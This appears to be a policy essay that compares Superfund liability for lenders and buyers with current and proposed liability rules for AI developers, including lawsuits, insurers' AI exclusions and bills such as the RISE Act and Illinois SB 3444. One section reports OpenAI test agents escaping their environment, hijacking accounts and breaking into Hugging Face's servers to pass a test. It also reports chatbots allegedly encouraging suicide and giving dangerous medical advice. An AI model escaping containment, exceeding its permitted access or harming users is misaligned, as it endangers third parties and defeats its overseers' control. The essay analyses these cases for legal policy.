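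The comparison may exaggerate the increase in total pollution. It partly compares plants with the same parent, so if a company moved waste from an old site to a newly protected one, the estimate would count both the fall at the first plant and the rise at the second. The data, like those in Bellon's study, cover reported waste but not later cleanup bills. In *Discussion*, a response given at a finance conference, Sussman (2019) praised the study's execution but suggested that legislators and regulators might have reacted to the ruling later, which could have offset some of its effect.

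The Bestfoods ruling also complicates Bellon's result. It gave parent companies more protection in some states, including Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and his data run to 1999. Some of the pollution he attributes to lenders in the last year or two may therefore be due to parent companies. The ruling cannot explain the whole result, because he found that the increase had begun by 1996 and 1997, before the ruling.

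I find the parent company study more convincing than the lender study because it compares more regions and includes a good check on plants without parent companies. But the relationship it examines is less like those covered by the brownfields laws. A parent company chooses its subsidiary's managers, approves its spending and takes its profits, while a bank usually has less control and the buyer of a brownfield site had no part in polluting it.

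### Did protecting buyers make owners less careful?

The 2002 protection for buyers could still affect the firms they buy from. A factory owner who expects buyers to avoid polluted land has a reason to keep the site clean. Once buyers are safe from liability, pollution takes less off the sale price, and the owner has a weaker reason to prevent it.

Protecting buyers from liability can also give current owners more reason to take care. If protected buyers offer more for industrial land, its owner has more to lose in a bankruptcy. In the tank example, a firm with $19 million doesn't buy the tanks, but it would if its land became worth $2 million more.

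The evidence on buyers favours the second effect, though not consistently. *Redeploying dirty assets* (Chen, 2025) found that exempting purchasers from liability for past contamination reduced toxic emissions and bankruptcy risk. Firms with few assets and weak finances accounted for the fall in emissions. An earlier poster by Chen, *Creditor Control of Environmental Activity*, reported nearly the opposite for firms that had recently broken the terms of their loans. In the industries that benefited most from the 2002 law, ground pollution at these firms rose by 14 to 25 percent after it passed. Chen attributed the rise to lenders worrying less about pollution once they could sell contaminated land more easily.

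The two results are hard to reconcile, because firms that break their loan terms are often in financial trouble. The 2025 article deserves more weight because it is published and more general. Together with the two earlier studies, it suggests that the effect of relief on care depends on who is protected. Relief made pollution worse when it protected someone who could influence a working factory, but probably not when it protected someone who took over old waste.

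### Who pays when nobody responsible can?

Many of the largest cleanup bills do not involve an exemption from liability. Akey and Appel describe Superfund claims against the chemical firms Lyondell ($4.8 billion) and Chemtura ($2.1 billion) and the mining firm Asarco ($3.6 billion). All three filed for bankruptcy, and EPA recovered only a fraction of its claims.

Bankruptcy law can make the shortfall larger. In the US, the trustee of a bankrupt firm can sometimes abandon property that would cost more to keep than it is worth, and English law has a similar procedure. Vaccari and Coordes (2026), in *Environmental Roulette in Insolvency*, argue that both procedures push cleanup costs onto other people. The firm's valuable assets can then go to its creditors while others are left to deal with its contaminated land.

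If other responsible parties are solvent, joint and several liability can make them cover the missing money, called the orphan share. Spence (2002), in *The Never Ending Story*, notes that industry objected from the start to this and to EPA's practice of suing the wealthiest firms even when they had contributed little waste. He argued that charging truly innocent parties might be unconstitutional, based on a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court stopped the government from charging a company for the health benefits of miners it had employed decades earlier. Courts have mostly rejected such challenges to Superfund, but the argument shows why charging another party isn't always fairer than using public money.

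If nobody solvent is left to pay, EPA can clean up the worst sites with money from the fund. For the fund's first fifteen years, most of that money came from taxes on oil and chemicals and, from 1986, a small tax on large companies' income. All these taxes lapsed at the end of 1995. By 2003 EPA had spent nearly all of the remaining balance, and general revenue, which comes from ordinary taxpayers, then became the main source.

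Congress restored the chemical taxes in the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021. Firms have paid them since July 2022 at twice the old rates, and the taxes are due to expire at the end of 2031. A separate law in 2022 restored the oil tax from January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel, rising with inflation, but Congress did not restore the company income tax.

The restored taxes move the cost of ownerless sites from the general public back towards industry, but not to the firms that polluted them. Because a careful chemical maker pays the same rate as a careless one, the taxes don't give a firm any reason to fix its tanks, though they may slightly discourage the use of hazardous chemicals by making them more expensive.

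### How much did the exemptions themselves cost?

Congress could have exempted lenders without letting the Superfund taxes lapse, or let the taxes lapse without exempting lenders. The exemption therefore cost the public only the cleanup costs that lenders would otherwise have paid or prevented. The effects of the lapse are easily blamed on the exemption because the two came within nine months of each other.

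The table shows this for a hypothetical $10 million cleanup, leaving out the value of the land. In the first three rows, the pollution predates the bank's loan.

| What would happen without the exemption | Public pays if banks are liable | Public pays if banks are exempt | Due to the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The polluter pays | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The polluter is bankrupt and the bank refuses to lend | $10 million | $10 million | Nothing |
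| The polluter is bankrupt and the bank lends, then has to pay | Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |
| The bank makes its borrower prevent the pollution | Nothing | $10 million | $10 million |

In the second row, a liable bank that stays away pays for nothing, so exempting it costs the public no money. The case in the third row was probably rare. The government had seldom made lenders pay before 1996, and the bills in the Maryland Bank and Fleet Factors cases were far below $10 million. Where other responsible parties were solvent, exempting a lender raised their share of the bill before it cost taxpayers anything.

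The fourth row could include a large hidden cost. If Bellon is right, some pollution happened because banks stopped putting pressure on their borrowers. Nobody has estimated how much of it will need a publicly funded cleanup, and the public might not have to pay until decades later. A bankruptcy would still be the immediate reason the public had to pay, but the exemption would have contributed.

Buyer protection can also cost the public money when a liable owner sells to a protected buyer, because EPA may then be unable to hold either of them liable. Suppose Dunn, who bought the old plating works after the dumping had stopped, has $3 million. While he owns the land, EPA can make him pay towards the cleanup. If he tells Evans about the solvents and sells to her, he can escape liability as a former owner, unless a court decides that waste leaking during his ownership counted as disposal. Evans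 isn't liable either if she meets the conditions of the 2002 law. EPA's windfall lien could recover up to $1.5 million from the land in the earlier example, half of what Dunn had. But Dunn didn't cause the pollution, and without a protected buyer the site might have stayed empty.

Lawmakers can deal with bankruptcy more directly than by making lenders liable for everything. Sussman suggested requiring polluting industries to carry insurance for environmental damage, or giving environmental debts priority over a bankrupt firm's other debts. US law already makes the operators of many ships prove they can pay for pollution, often through an insurer's guarantee.

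Canadian courts have used the second approach. Boyer and Laffont describe the 1991 case of Lamford Forest Products, a sawmill company whose expected cleanup costs exceeded the value of its assets. The court put the cleanup ahead of the secured lenders' claims. The lenders could lose their loans but would not have to pay anything more, which resembles the partial liability that the economic models support. Under this rule, a bank has a reason to check its borrower's tanks and can calculate its maximum loss before it lends.

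### Water utilities and PFOA

The same arguments have returned over PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting chemicals that manufacturers used in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. In April 2024 EPA added them to the hazardous substances that Superfund covers, effective that July. Both chemicals are found in drinking water and sewage. A water utility that filters them out has to dispose of the used filters, and a sewage works can have them in its sludge. Either could become a responsible party if its waste contaminates a site.

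Utilities, landfill operators and others call themselves "passive receivers" of chemicals that somebody else made, and want Congress to exempt them. On the day it announced the new rule, EPA tried to reassure some of them by saying it did not intend to pursue public water and sewage systems, publicly run landfills, public airports, local fire departments, or farms that had spread sludge on their fields. EPA's statement doesn't stop private companies from suing, a problem lenders also faced after the courts annulled EPA's lender rule in 1994. A chemical maker with a large cleanup bill could still sue a town's sewage works for a contribution.

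In February 2025 members of the House introduced a bill to exempt water and sewage utilities that handle the chemicals lawfully from Superfund liability, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. In September 2025 EPA decided to keep the two chemicals on the Superfund list and said that protecting passive receivers properly would need new legislation. Congress had not passed an exemption by the end of 2025.

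The utilities have a stronger case for relief than the parent companies in Bestfoods. They did not profit from making the chemicals, and federal limits on PFOA and PFOS in drinking water will require many of them to remove it. They can't avoid liability by stopping the activity, as a bank can by refusing a loan. They are rarely judgment-proof because they can raise water bills, which means the people whose water was contaminated would often pay for the utility's liability.

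However, a utility does make choices that affect pollution. It can pay more for safer disposal of its filters, and a sewage works can often require a factory to treat its waste before sending it down the drain. Environmental groups oppose a broad exemption partly for this reason. The bill's requirement to follow the law addresses this only where the disposal rules are strict enough. A better exemption would also require a sewage works to look for industrial sources and act on what it finds, much as the 2002 law makes a buyer investigate and take reasonable steps.

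Who would pay instead of the utilities depends on whether the manufacturers stay solvent. In 2023 the manufacturer 3M agreed to pay US public water systems at least $10.3 billion over these and related chemicals. Kidde-Fenwal, which had sold firefighting foam, filed for bankruptcy the same year. An exemption would mostly cost 3M money at a site that 3M has to clean up, but it could leave taxpayers or the neighbours with the cost at a site where the only polluter is bankrupt.

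### Volunteers at abandoned mines

Congress was more cautious about volunteers who wanted to clean up abandoned metal mines. Many of these mines leak acid and metals into rivers, and the companies that dug them disappeared long ago. Conservation groups, some states and some mining firms were willing to do the work but feared becoming liable for the whole site. Under the Clean Water Act, a volunteer who built a system to treat the polluted water could also become responsible for whatever flowed out of it, possibly forever. Volunteers therefore faced less risk if they did nothing, even though a partial cleanup would have helped the river.

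The Good Samaritan Remediation of Abandoned Hardrock Mines Act, which President Biden signed on 17 December 2024, protects volunteers who get a permit from EPA. An applicant must have had no part in creating the mine waste and must not already be liable for cleaning it up. It must also show that it has the money to finish the job and deal with problems along the way, which keeps out judgment-proof volunteers. The project must be low-risk and improve conditions at the site, but it doesn't have to clean up everything.

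It makes sense to check the plans first because work at a mine can cause serious pollution. In August 2015 a crew working for EPA at the Gold King mine in Colorado accidentally released about 3 million gallons of polluted water, which turned the Animas River orange. A volunteer with full protection from liability and no supervision could cause a similar spill and leave others to pay for the damage.

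The law is a pilot that lets EPA issue at most 15 permits over seven years, until December 2031. The country has tens of thousands of abandoned metal mines, so even a successful pilot will reach very few of them. Unlike a buyer of contaminated land, a mine volunteer has to wait for EPA's approval, but it knows before starting work what it must do to stay protected.

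## What are AI developers liable for now, and who is holding back because of it?

The United States has no federal law that assigns liability for harm from AI the way Superfund does for contaminated land. People harmed by AI systems have to rely mainly on state tort law and consumer protection law. They can sue the developer, the firm that built the system, or the deployer, the firm or professional that put it to use, but it is often unclear whether either would have to pay. In 1990, many lenders refused loans because of similar uncertainty. There is much less evidence that anyone is refusing to build or use AI for this reason.

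### Negligence and product liability in the US

To win a negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a harm it should have foreseen. A developer with many users can usually say that it did not know what any one of them was about to do. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

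There are also few precedents on what reasonable care requires of a developer, or on who pays when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) causes damage, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

Product liability can be easier for the injured person, because the maker of a defective product may owe compensation no matter how careful it was. But many states judge a complaint about a product's design by asking whether the maker could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether it was careless. The injured person also has to prove that the defect caused the harm. Superfund is much harsher, because Dunn, who bought the old plating works, could owe the whole cost of the cleanup without having made, spilled or neglected anything.

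Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that a book's contents were not a product but suggested that faulty software might be. A chatbot is software whose output is text, so both plaintiffs and developers can cite that ruling. A pending Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would allow product liability claims against developers and deployers nationwide, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

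### The chatbot suits

The best-known ruling on this point came in a suit by Megan Garcia of Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 she sued the company, its two founders, and Google, which had just rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

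In May 2025 the trial judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for Garcia's complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties later settled, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction, and other judges are free to reject it.

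*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed over two days in October, eight by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. Four of the private suits came from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, who had already filed a dozen. A coordinated proceeding in California combines many of these cases. In one of the new suits, Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence over the death of a 15-year-old.

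In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive, which they say amounted to practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Google is being sued because its chatbot, Gemini, allegedly helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

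The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. A court can rule on that accusation without deciding whether a chatbot is a product, and a developer can reduce the risk of similar lawsuits by promising less about safety. Iowa also makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida sued over similar concerns in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same arguments. They may well disagree, as the appeals courts did about lenders' liability under Superfund.

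### Europe's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes software a product under EU law, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

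The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, courts can give claimants access to the developer's evidence. Courts must presume a defect if the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If proof would be excessively difficult, a court can accept that a defect was likely. A claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

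Deployers can also count as manufacturers. A hospital that substantially retrains a developer's model outside the developer's control and puts it into service could be liable for defects in the retrained model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling someone else's agent under its own brand could be liable too.

Companies can't claim under the directive, and people can claim only for death, injury (including medically certified damage to mental health), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. They can't claim for money that an AI agent loses. ActuIA notes that the bank JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses of its own AI agent, and the directive would not change that.

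The directive also leaves some doubt about chatbots. It treats AI systems as products but excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous medical advice counts as part of the product or as information. Conway faced much the same problem in Florida.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people prove that a developer or deployer was at fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right argued that the EU already had enough rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, claims outside the product directive depend on each country's own law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir,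 2026) describes a debate over who should be responsible for harm caused while a developer is still testing a system. An incident in the US had made that problem urgent a few months earlier.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers (Law360, *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*). The models were trying to pass the test, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). In August OpenAI published an account of the failures behind the breach (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*).

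The case for holding the developer responsible is strong. OpenAI built the models and designed and ran the test, so it was both developer and deployer. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been hijacking Hugging Face accounts and looking for weaknesses in the site since May. If OpenAI could have noticed this then, it will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the July break-in. It also cannot blame the models in a California court, because a 2025 state law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own.

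Even so, it is not obvious which law OpenAI broke. Laws against hacking generally require someone to have gained access knowingly, and OpenAI's staff may not have known what the agents were doing. A public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in September and tried to meet this requirement in two ways. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges the agents themselves acted "knowingly", and that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind. LASST also alleges that OpenAI had switched off the agents' safeguards against hacking and given them tasks they could not solve as intended.

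The suit may not settle who pays for such damage, because LASST wants a court order to prevent further break-ins. A judge could also dismiss the case solely because LASST is not the company whose servers the agents entered.

If the victim sued for negligence, its own security would also be at issue. OpenAI and other technology companies have published a letter urging every organisation to treat cyber defence as an urgent priority. LASST considers this an attempt to make other people pay for OpenAI's decisions. A court could still reduce a victim's compensation if the victim had ignored obvious weaknesses. The two months of probing could weaken both sides' cases, since Hugging Face, too, might have had a chance to notice it.

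Responsibility would be harder to divide if a customer had been running the agent. Suppose a logistics firm buys an agent from a developer, removes some of its restrictions, and runs it. The agent breaks into a factory's control system and wrecks machinery worth $10 million. A California jury finds all three careless and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the logistics firm, and 10 percent to the factory, which had never changed its default password.

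The factory loses a tenth of its claim and can recover $9 million. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses of this kind, so the factory can collect the full $9 million from the developer, which can then try to recover $3 million from the logistics firm. If the logistics firm is bankrupt, the developer bears that $3 million too, which puts it in the same position as Cole at the plating works. But the developer's own choices contributed to the damage, which was never true of Dunn or his bank.

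A firm that suffers only financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, might recover much less, because US courts are reluctant to award damages for such losses in negligence cases. The European directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it compensates only individuals. It also may not cover a model that its developer has not yet released.

### Insurers are excluding AI

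The clearest sign that anyone is backing away from AI liability comes from insurers. Most businesses buy general liability insurance, which pays when someone sues them over an injury or damaged property. Older policies rarely mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered harm it caused. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that supplies standard policy wording, made three clauses that exclude generative AI available to insurers. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). The other two remove only part of that cover.

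By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use these clauses or their own versions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's work.

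The figure of 2,369 has the same weakness as the bankers' survey of 1991. It comes from insurers' filings with regulators, so it does not show how many customers have lost cover or how much business those customers do with AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), said in July that insurers were still deciding how broad to make their exclusions. How widely insurers use the exclusions may become clear only as customers renew their policies. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

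Customers have few ways to replace the cover. In August, no "admitted" product replaced it (Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). An admitted product comes from an insurer that a state has licensed and whose policies the state's regulator oversees. Specialists sell some cover outside that system. In 2025, for example, the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs badly.

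Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had not bought AI policies and that insurers were removing AI coverage from policies faster than they were adding it. She also said that standard cybersecurity measures had not helped in 92 percent of AI incidents, which would make it hard for insurers to judge a customer's risk by the checks they already use. Kenneally's company sells data to insurers that want to price AI risk, so she has an interest in stressing these problems.

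Insurers' caution is fairly good evidence that they expect claims and cannot price them, but not that the claims would be unjustified or that their customers are using AI less.

### Are doctors, firms and developers holding back?

In a 2023 survey by the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, nearly nine in ten doctors said that not being liable for an AI model's errors was important to whether they adopted such tools. About as many said data privacy was. The share of doctors using AI then rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024, even though they had gained no general protection from liability.

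Like the brownfield developers surveyed, doctors could say they wanted protection without giving anything up. Their later behaviour suggests that most were willing to use AI without it for at least some purposes. Much of the early use was for paperwork such as visit notes, so fear of lawsuits could still be delaying riskier uses such as diagnosis. Doctors may also avoid AI diagnoses because they doubt their accuracy, and a change in liability law would not remove that doubt.

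Other businesses are adopting AI quickly despite the legal uncertainty. Eastland mentions Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines that are using agents in a growing range of operations. JPMorgan, for example, offered its agent but left the risk of losses with its clients. A lender in 1990 could not protect itself this way, because no contract with a borrower could stop EPA from billing it for cleanup.

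Character.AI is the clearest example of a developer restricting a product under legal pressure. In November 2025 it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This is poor evidence of over-caution, because the lawsuits against the company concerned deaths and serious harm among those users. If the harm prevented by the restriction outweighed the benefit lost, liability worked as it should. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, since regulators and politicians were also pressing the company to protect children.

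Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 is better evidence of the judgment-proof problem than of over-caution. The company owed more than $50 million, and Disney's opening bid of $20 million would cover at most two-fifths of that, so anyone with an unpaid injury claim would have to compete with its other creditors. People may come to cite Character.AI as a company that lawsuits destroyed, but it gave both legal and operational reasons for filing, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. It also told the court that high development costs had sunk it, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and it had lost its founders and dozens of other staff to Google two years before it filed.

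Some companies have withheld AI products because of regulation. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a new model that handled both images and text, because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. It was mainly concerned about using Europeans' data to train models. A safe harbour against injury suits would not have changed that decision.

If anything, the leading developers' behaviour suggests too little caution. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT, around 1 October 2026, less than three months after the Hugging Face disclosure and two days after LASST filed its suit. The states suing OpenAI allege that it rushes from one release to the next without enough safety testing. Some developers' leaders are also concerned about the speed of development. Pringle reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in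 September calling on AI companies to slow down, and said that governments would have to help coordinate this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune that it would be "insane" not to change how companies work and put guardrails around the technology.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". Each company can slow its own releases, but one that does so alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. Amodei's request for coordination makes sense if competition is pushing companies to go faster than they think is safe. Fear of liability would encourage them to slow down, but so far it has not been strong enough to make them do so.

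Public releases don't show which products a developer's lawyers stopped. Smaller developers may be more cautious than OpenAI because they have less money for lawyers. This evidence may therefore miss some over-caution, but any such caution has not kept the most powerful systems off the market.

### Who is in the position of the 1990 lender?

Nobody in AI is in exactly the same position as a lender facing Superfund liability in 1990. That lender had not caused the pollution and did not run the site, but it could owe far more than it stood to gain, and it could stop a project by refusing to finance it.

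| | Controls the AI system? | Closest role in the brownfields cases | Signs of holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, its design and training | The firm that ran the works | Few |
| Deployer | Partly, through how it uses the system | A buyer who keeps the works running | Some concern, but rising use |
| Insurer | No | The lender | Widespread exclusions |

Developers are the least like lenders, because their decisions about design and testing affect how much harm their systems do. A deployer is a little like the buyer of a contaminated site, since it takes on a system that may have hidden defects. But the site was contaminated before the buyer acquired it, whereas a deployer's daily choices can cause or prevent new harm.

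Insurers most closely resemble the lenders who feared Superfund liability. They don't build or run AI systems, they struggle to estimate the risk, and many are withdrawing. But an insurer chooses to take on liability by contract and can limit what it pays on each policy, while a lender could face a cleanup bill that its contract didn't cap. Insurers worry more that the same fault in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once.

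The effects of insurers' withdrawal also differ, because many firms can use AI without insurance. Suppose an engineering firm saves $60,000 a year by using AI to help write safety reports. Each year there is a 1 percent chance that a mistake injures someone and leads to a $4 million claim, which is also the true cost of the harm. The expected cost is $40,000 a year, less than the saving, so using the AI is worthwhile. But if the firm has $5 million in assets, an AI exclusion in its insurance may make it too cautious to use the tool, because one claim could nearly ruin it.

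A firm with only $500,000 can lose no more than that, so its own expected cost is just $5,000 a year. It would keep using the AI even if doing so saved it only $10,000 and did more harm than good. Many firms may not have noticed that they have lost their cover, in which case the exclusion gives them no reason to change what they do. A likely result of an insurer excluding AI is that the firm keeps using it and nobody can pay an injured person, whereas a bank's refusal to lend in 1990 usually left a site empty.

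## What has been proposed to limit or extend AI developers' liability?

Some US lawmakers want to shield AI developers from lawsuits, and others want to make them easier to sue. Congress had passed none of their bills by early December 2026. Both sides complain that the present law is unclear, but they disagree about who should pay damages.

### The RISE Act: protection when professionals use AI

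U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. The bill would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over mistakes their products make while licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, are using them to serve clients. Its definition of a developer includes a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand.

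In return, the developer would have to publish two documents before releasing the product and keep them up to date:

- a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limitations;
- a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rate its answers during training.

The developer would also have to tell professionals clearly about the product's known limitations and failures. It could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but only with a written justification. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, or use outside professional work.

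Lummis gives two reasons in the bill's findings: uncertainty about liability is slowing the use of AI in the professions, and professionals can't judge a tool if they don't know how it works. The bill would help with the second problem, since hidden prompts and raters' instructions reveal much more about a tool than sales material does.

The main objection is that publishing a fault does not fix it. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a tumour-detection tool to hospitals, knowing that it works badly on scans from older machines, but publishes that weakness. A radiologist relies on the tool and misses a tumour, causing the patient $2 million of harm. A jury would put 60 percent of the blame on the developer and 40 percent on the radiologist.

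In a state where each party pays only its own share, the patient could now collect $1.2 million from the developer and $800,000 from the radiologist. Under the RISE Act, she would get only the $800,000. If the radiologist had been as careful as other good radiologists, the patient would probably get nothing. The bill assumes that a professional can catch the system's mistakes, which will become less realistic as AI gets better than professionals at more of their work.

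No regulator would check the documents in advance. After someone was hurt, a court would have to decide whether the model card was at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which is a low standard if the whole industry publishes poor ones. The deadline for updates is also lenient. A developer that discovered a serious new failure on 1 March would have until 31 March to disclose it, and would lose its protection only for harm the missing update caused after that date.

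Lummis wrote the bill to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress has not passed it.

### Illinois SB 3444: protection from the largest claims

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. The bill deals with "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

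The bill would protect developers of frontier models, the most powerful general systems. It defines these as models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. PPC Land (2026) cites a press report that OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta would probably qualify.

Such a developer would not be liable for critical harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results at release. A new model that the developer reasonably expected to be no riskier than an earlier one would need neither document. The bill does not make clear whether a developer would keep its protection if it ignored its published plan to watch for misuse after release.

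A developer with a suitable protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by agreeing to let a US federal agency evaluate its models. Nobody would have to approve the protocol itself in either case, and the models would not have to pass the federal evaluation. A developer that chose the federal evaluation would certify to the state's attorney general that the agreement existed, and a false certification would be illegal.

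OpenAI backed the bill. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that the company praised the bill for focusing on serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for federal rules. According to PPC Land, Cunningham also argued that the bill would encourage consistent safety standards. These are good reasons for one set of safety rules, but they don't explain why a developer that follows the rules should be immune when its carelessness kills people.

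Anthropic opposed the bill, and PPC Land lists it among the critics who argue that removing civil liability would weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm. Its opposition carries more weight because the bill would have given it the same protection as OpenAI. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, said its poll had found that 90 percent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. A question about exempting companies was likely to get that answer, and the result is weak evidence of what voters would think of the bill's conditions.

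In April 2026 Cunningham said he might change the bill before a vote, and that it was "highly unlikely" to end up with sweeping liability relief. At the time, the bill was in a Senate committee with a deadline of 24 April.

### California SB 813: certification by private bodies

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

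The bill would have required developers to be certified by outside experts before receiving immunity, which neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 would do. Supporters expected specialists to update standards faster than a legislature could. But if developers choose and pay their certifiers, the certifiers may compete for customers by being lenient, and courts would have to respect certificates that meant little. The bill stalled in the state Senate.

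### Did AI companies ask Washington for immunity?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability exemption when he testified to a House committee on 15 September 2026. He said that the labs were asking for an exemption and that Congress should not give them "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He argued that AI companies would be safest if they had to answer for what they built. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, has also argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland.

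Bessent's description fits OpenAI's support for SB 3444 much better than it fits the proposal Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just made. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the federal government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. He was probably asking for relief from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In June, Felstead (2026) had pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might stop AI companies from agreeing to pause development.

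An antitrust waiver for conversations would let Anthropic and OpenAI discuss a slowdown without the government suing them for colluding. It would not stop the family of someone harmed by a chatbot from suing either company. Bessent treated these two kinds of protection as the same when he told the committee that the labs wanted to slow down but were asking for "a waiver on liability". The reasons to be wary of letting the largest AI companies coordinate have to do with competition rather than compensation for victims.

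### The AI LEAD Act: one federal law on defective AI

In September 2025, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in the U.S. Senate. It would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable for such a defect, even if the harm came from foreseeable misuse.

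Strict liability would be narrower under the bill than under Superfund. In most cases over a product's design, the injured person would still have to prove that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. Leake & Andersson note that the bill is based partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. Much of the bill would apply familiar product liability rules to AI and settle whether a chatbot is a product.

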